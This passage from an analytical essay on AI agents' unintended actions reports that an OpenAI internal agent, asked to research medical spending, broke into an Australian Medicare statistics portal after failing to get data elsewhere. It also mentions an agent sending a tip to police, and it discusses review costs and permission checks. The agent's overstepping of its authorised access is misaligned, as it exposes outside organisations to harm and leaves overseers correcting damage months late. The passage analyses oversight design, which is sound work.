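Any burden fell on people who had no part in the test. Somebody had to deal with the tip, and a more convincing one could have taken detectives away from real leads or given a family false hope. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of all the cases found so far as minimal. That is a fair description, but a low impact that depends on someone else's spam filter is weak evidence that the action was safe. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so preventing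 this kind of harm no longer depends on outsiders.

### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

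| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
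| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | About 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Its email about the breach went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, until the next daily check. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government's procedures added more than a week before senior officials heard about the breach.

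The company reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a similar assurance in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded.

Here too, the agent had the facts it needed. A request to research spending doesn't authorise anyone to break into a portal, and a permission check could have rejected the action without estimating its consequences. Services Australia's security staff investigated, some of them working overnight, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

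*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two other cases that also took months to come to light, both of which OpenAI classed as critical. Such delays undermine the idea that people can make an action safe by correcting it afterwards. Correction works only if people detect the problem and respond while the damage can still be undone. They have fourteen days to restore the deleted folder, but once an outsider has read private data, it may already be too late.

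### When review becomes an external cost

Defenders of local judgement can reply that planned review is an ordinary division of labour. A reporter who hands in a draft with mistakes hasn't done anything unsafe, because an editor will read it. Similarly, an agent may draft a payment and leave the decision to a person. If the agent saves half an hour of work and the review takes four minutes, everyone involved benefits, and it would be odd to count the four minutes as harm.

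This is a good reply when the reviewer has agreed to the work and has the time, information and authority to refuse, because the review is then not an external cost. But the reviewer in the first example agreed to 480 minutes a day. When the company doubles its agents and the work grows to 800 minutes, either the reviewer works the other 320 unpaid, or the company leaves some actions unchecked and other people suffer any harm they cause. In both cases the cost has become external, even though the reviewer and the kind of work are the same.

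The Philadelphia police and Services Australia had no part in the tests, so all the time they spent dealing with the consequences was a burden others put on them. STOC's reviewers are in between. They agreed to review papers, but perhaps not twice as many, and an author who submits another paper doesn't compensate them for the hours they spend on it. Liability could make the people who cause this extra work compensate others for some of it, if somebody records the hours and can show who caused them.

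A company can also include its reviewers' remaining time in the agent's local information. In the first example, the gate could count requests and, after the 120th of the day, hold further ones until the next day or offer the agent a safer action that needs no review. A step-level check would then account for an aggregate effect, though it would cause some delay. This works when one company controls both the agents and the queue. A police tip line receives submissions from many unrelated companies' agents, and no company knows how many the others are sending, so the people who run the tip line have to set any limit.
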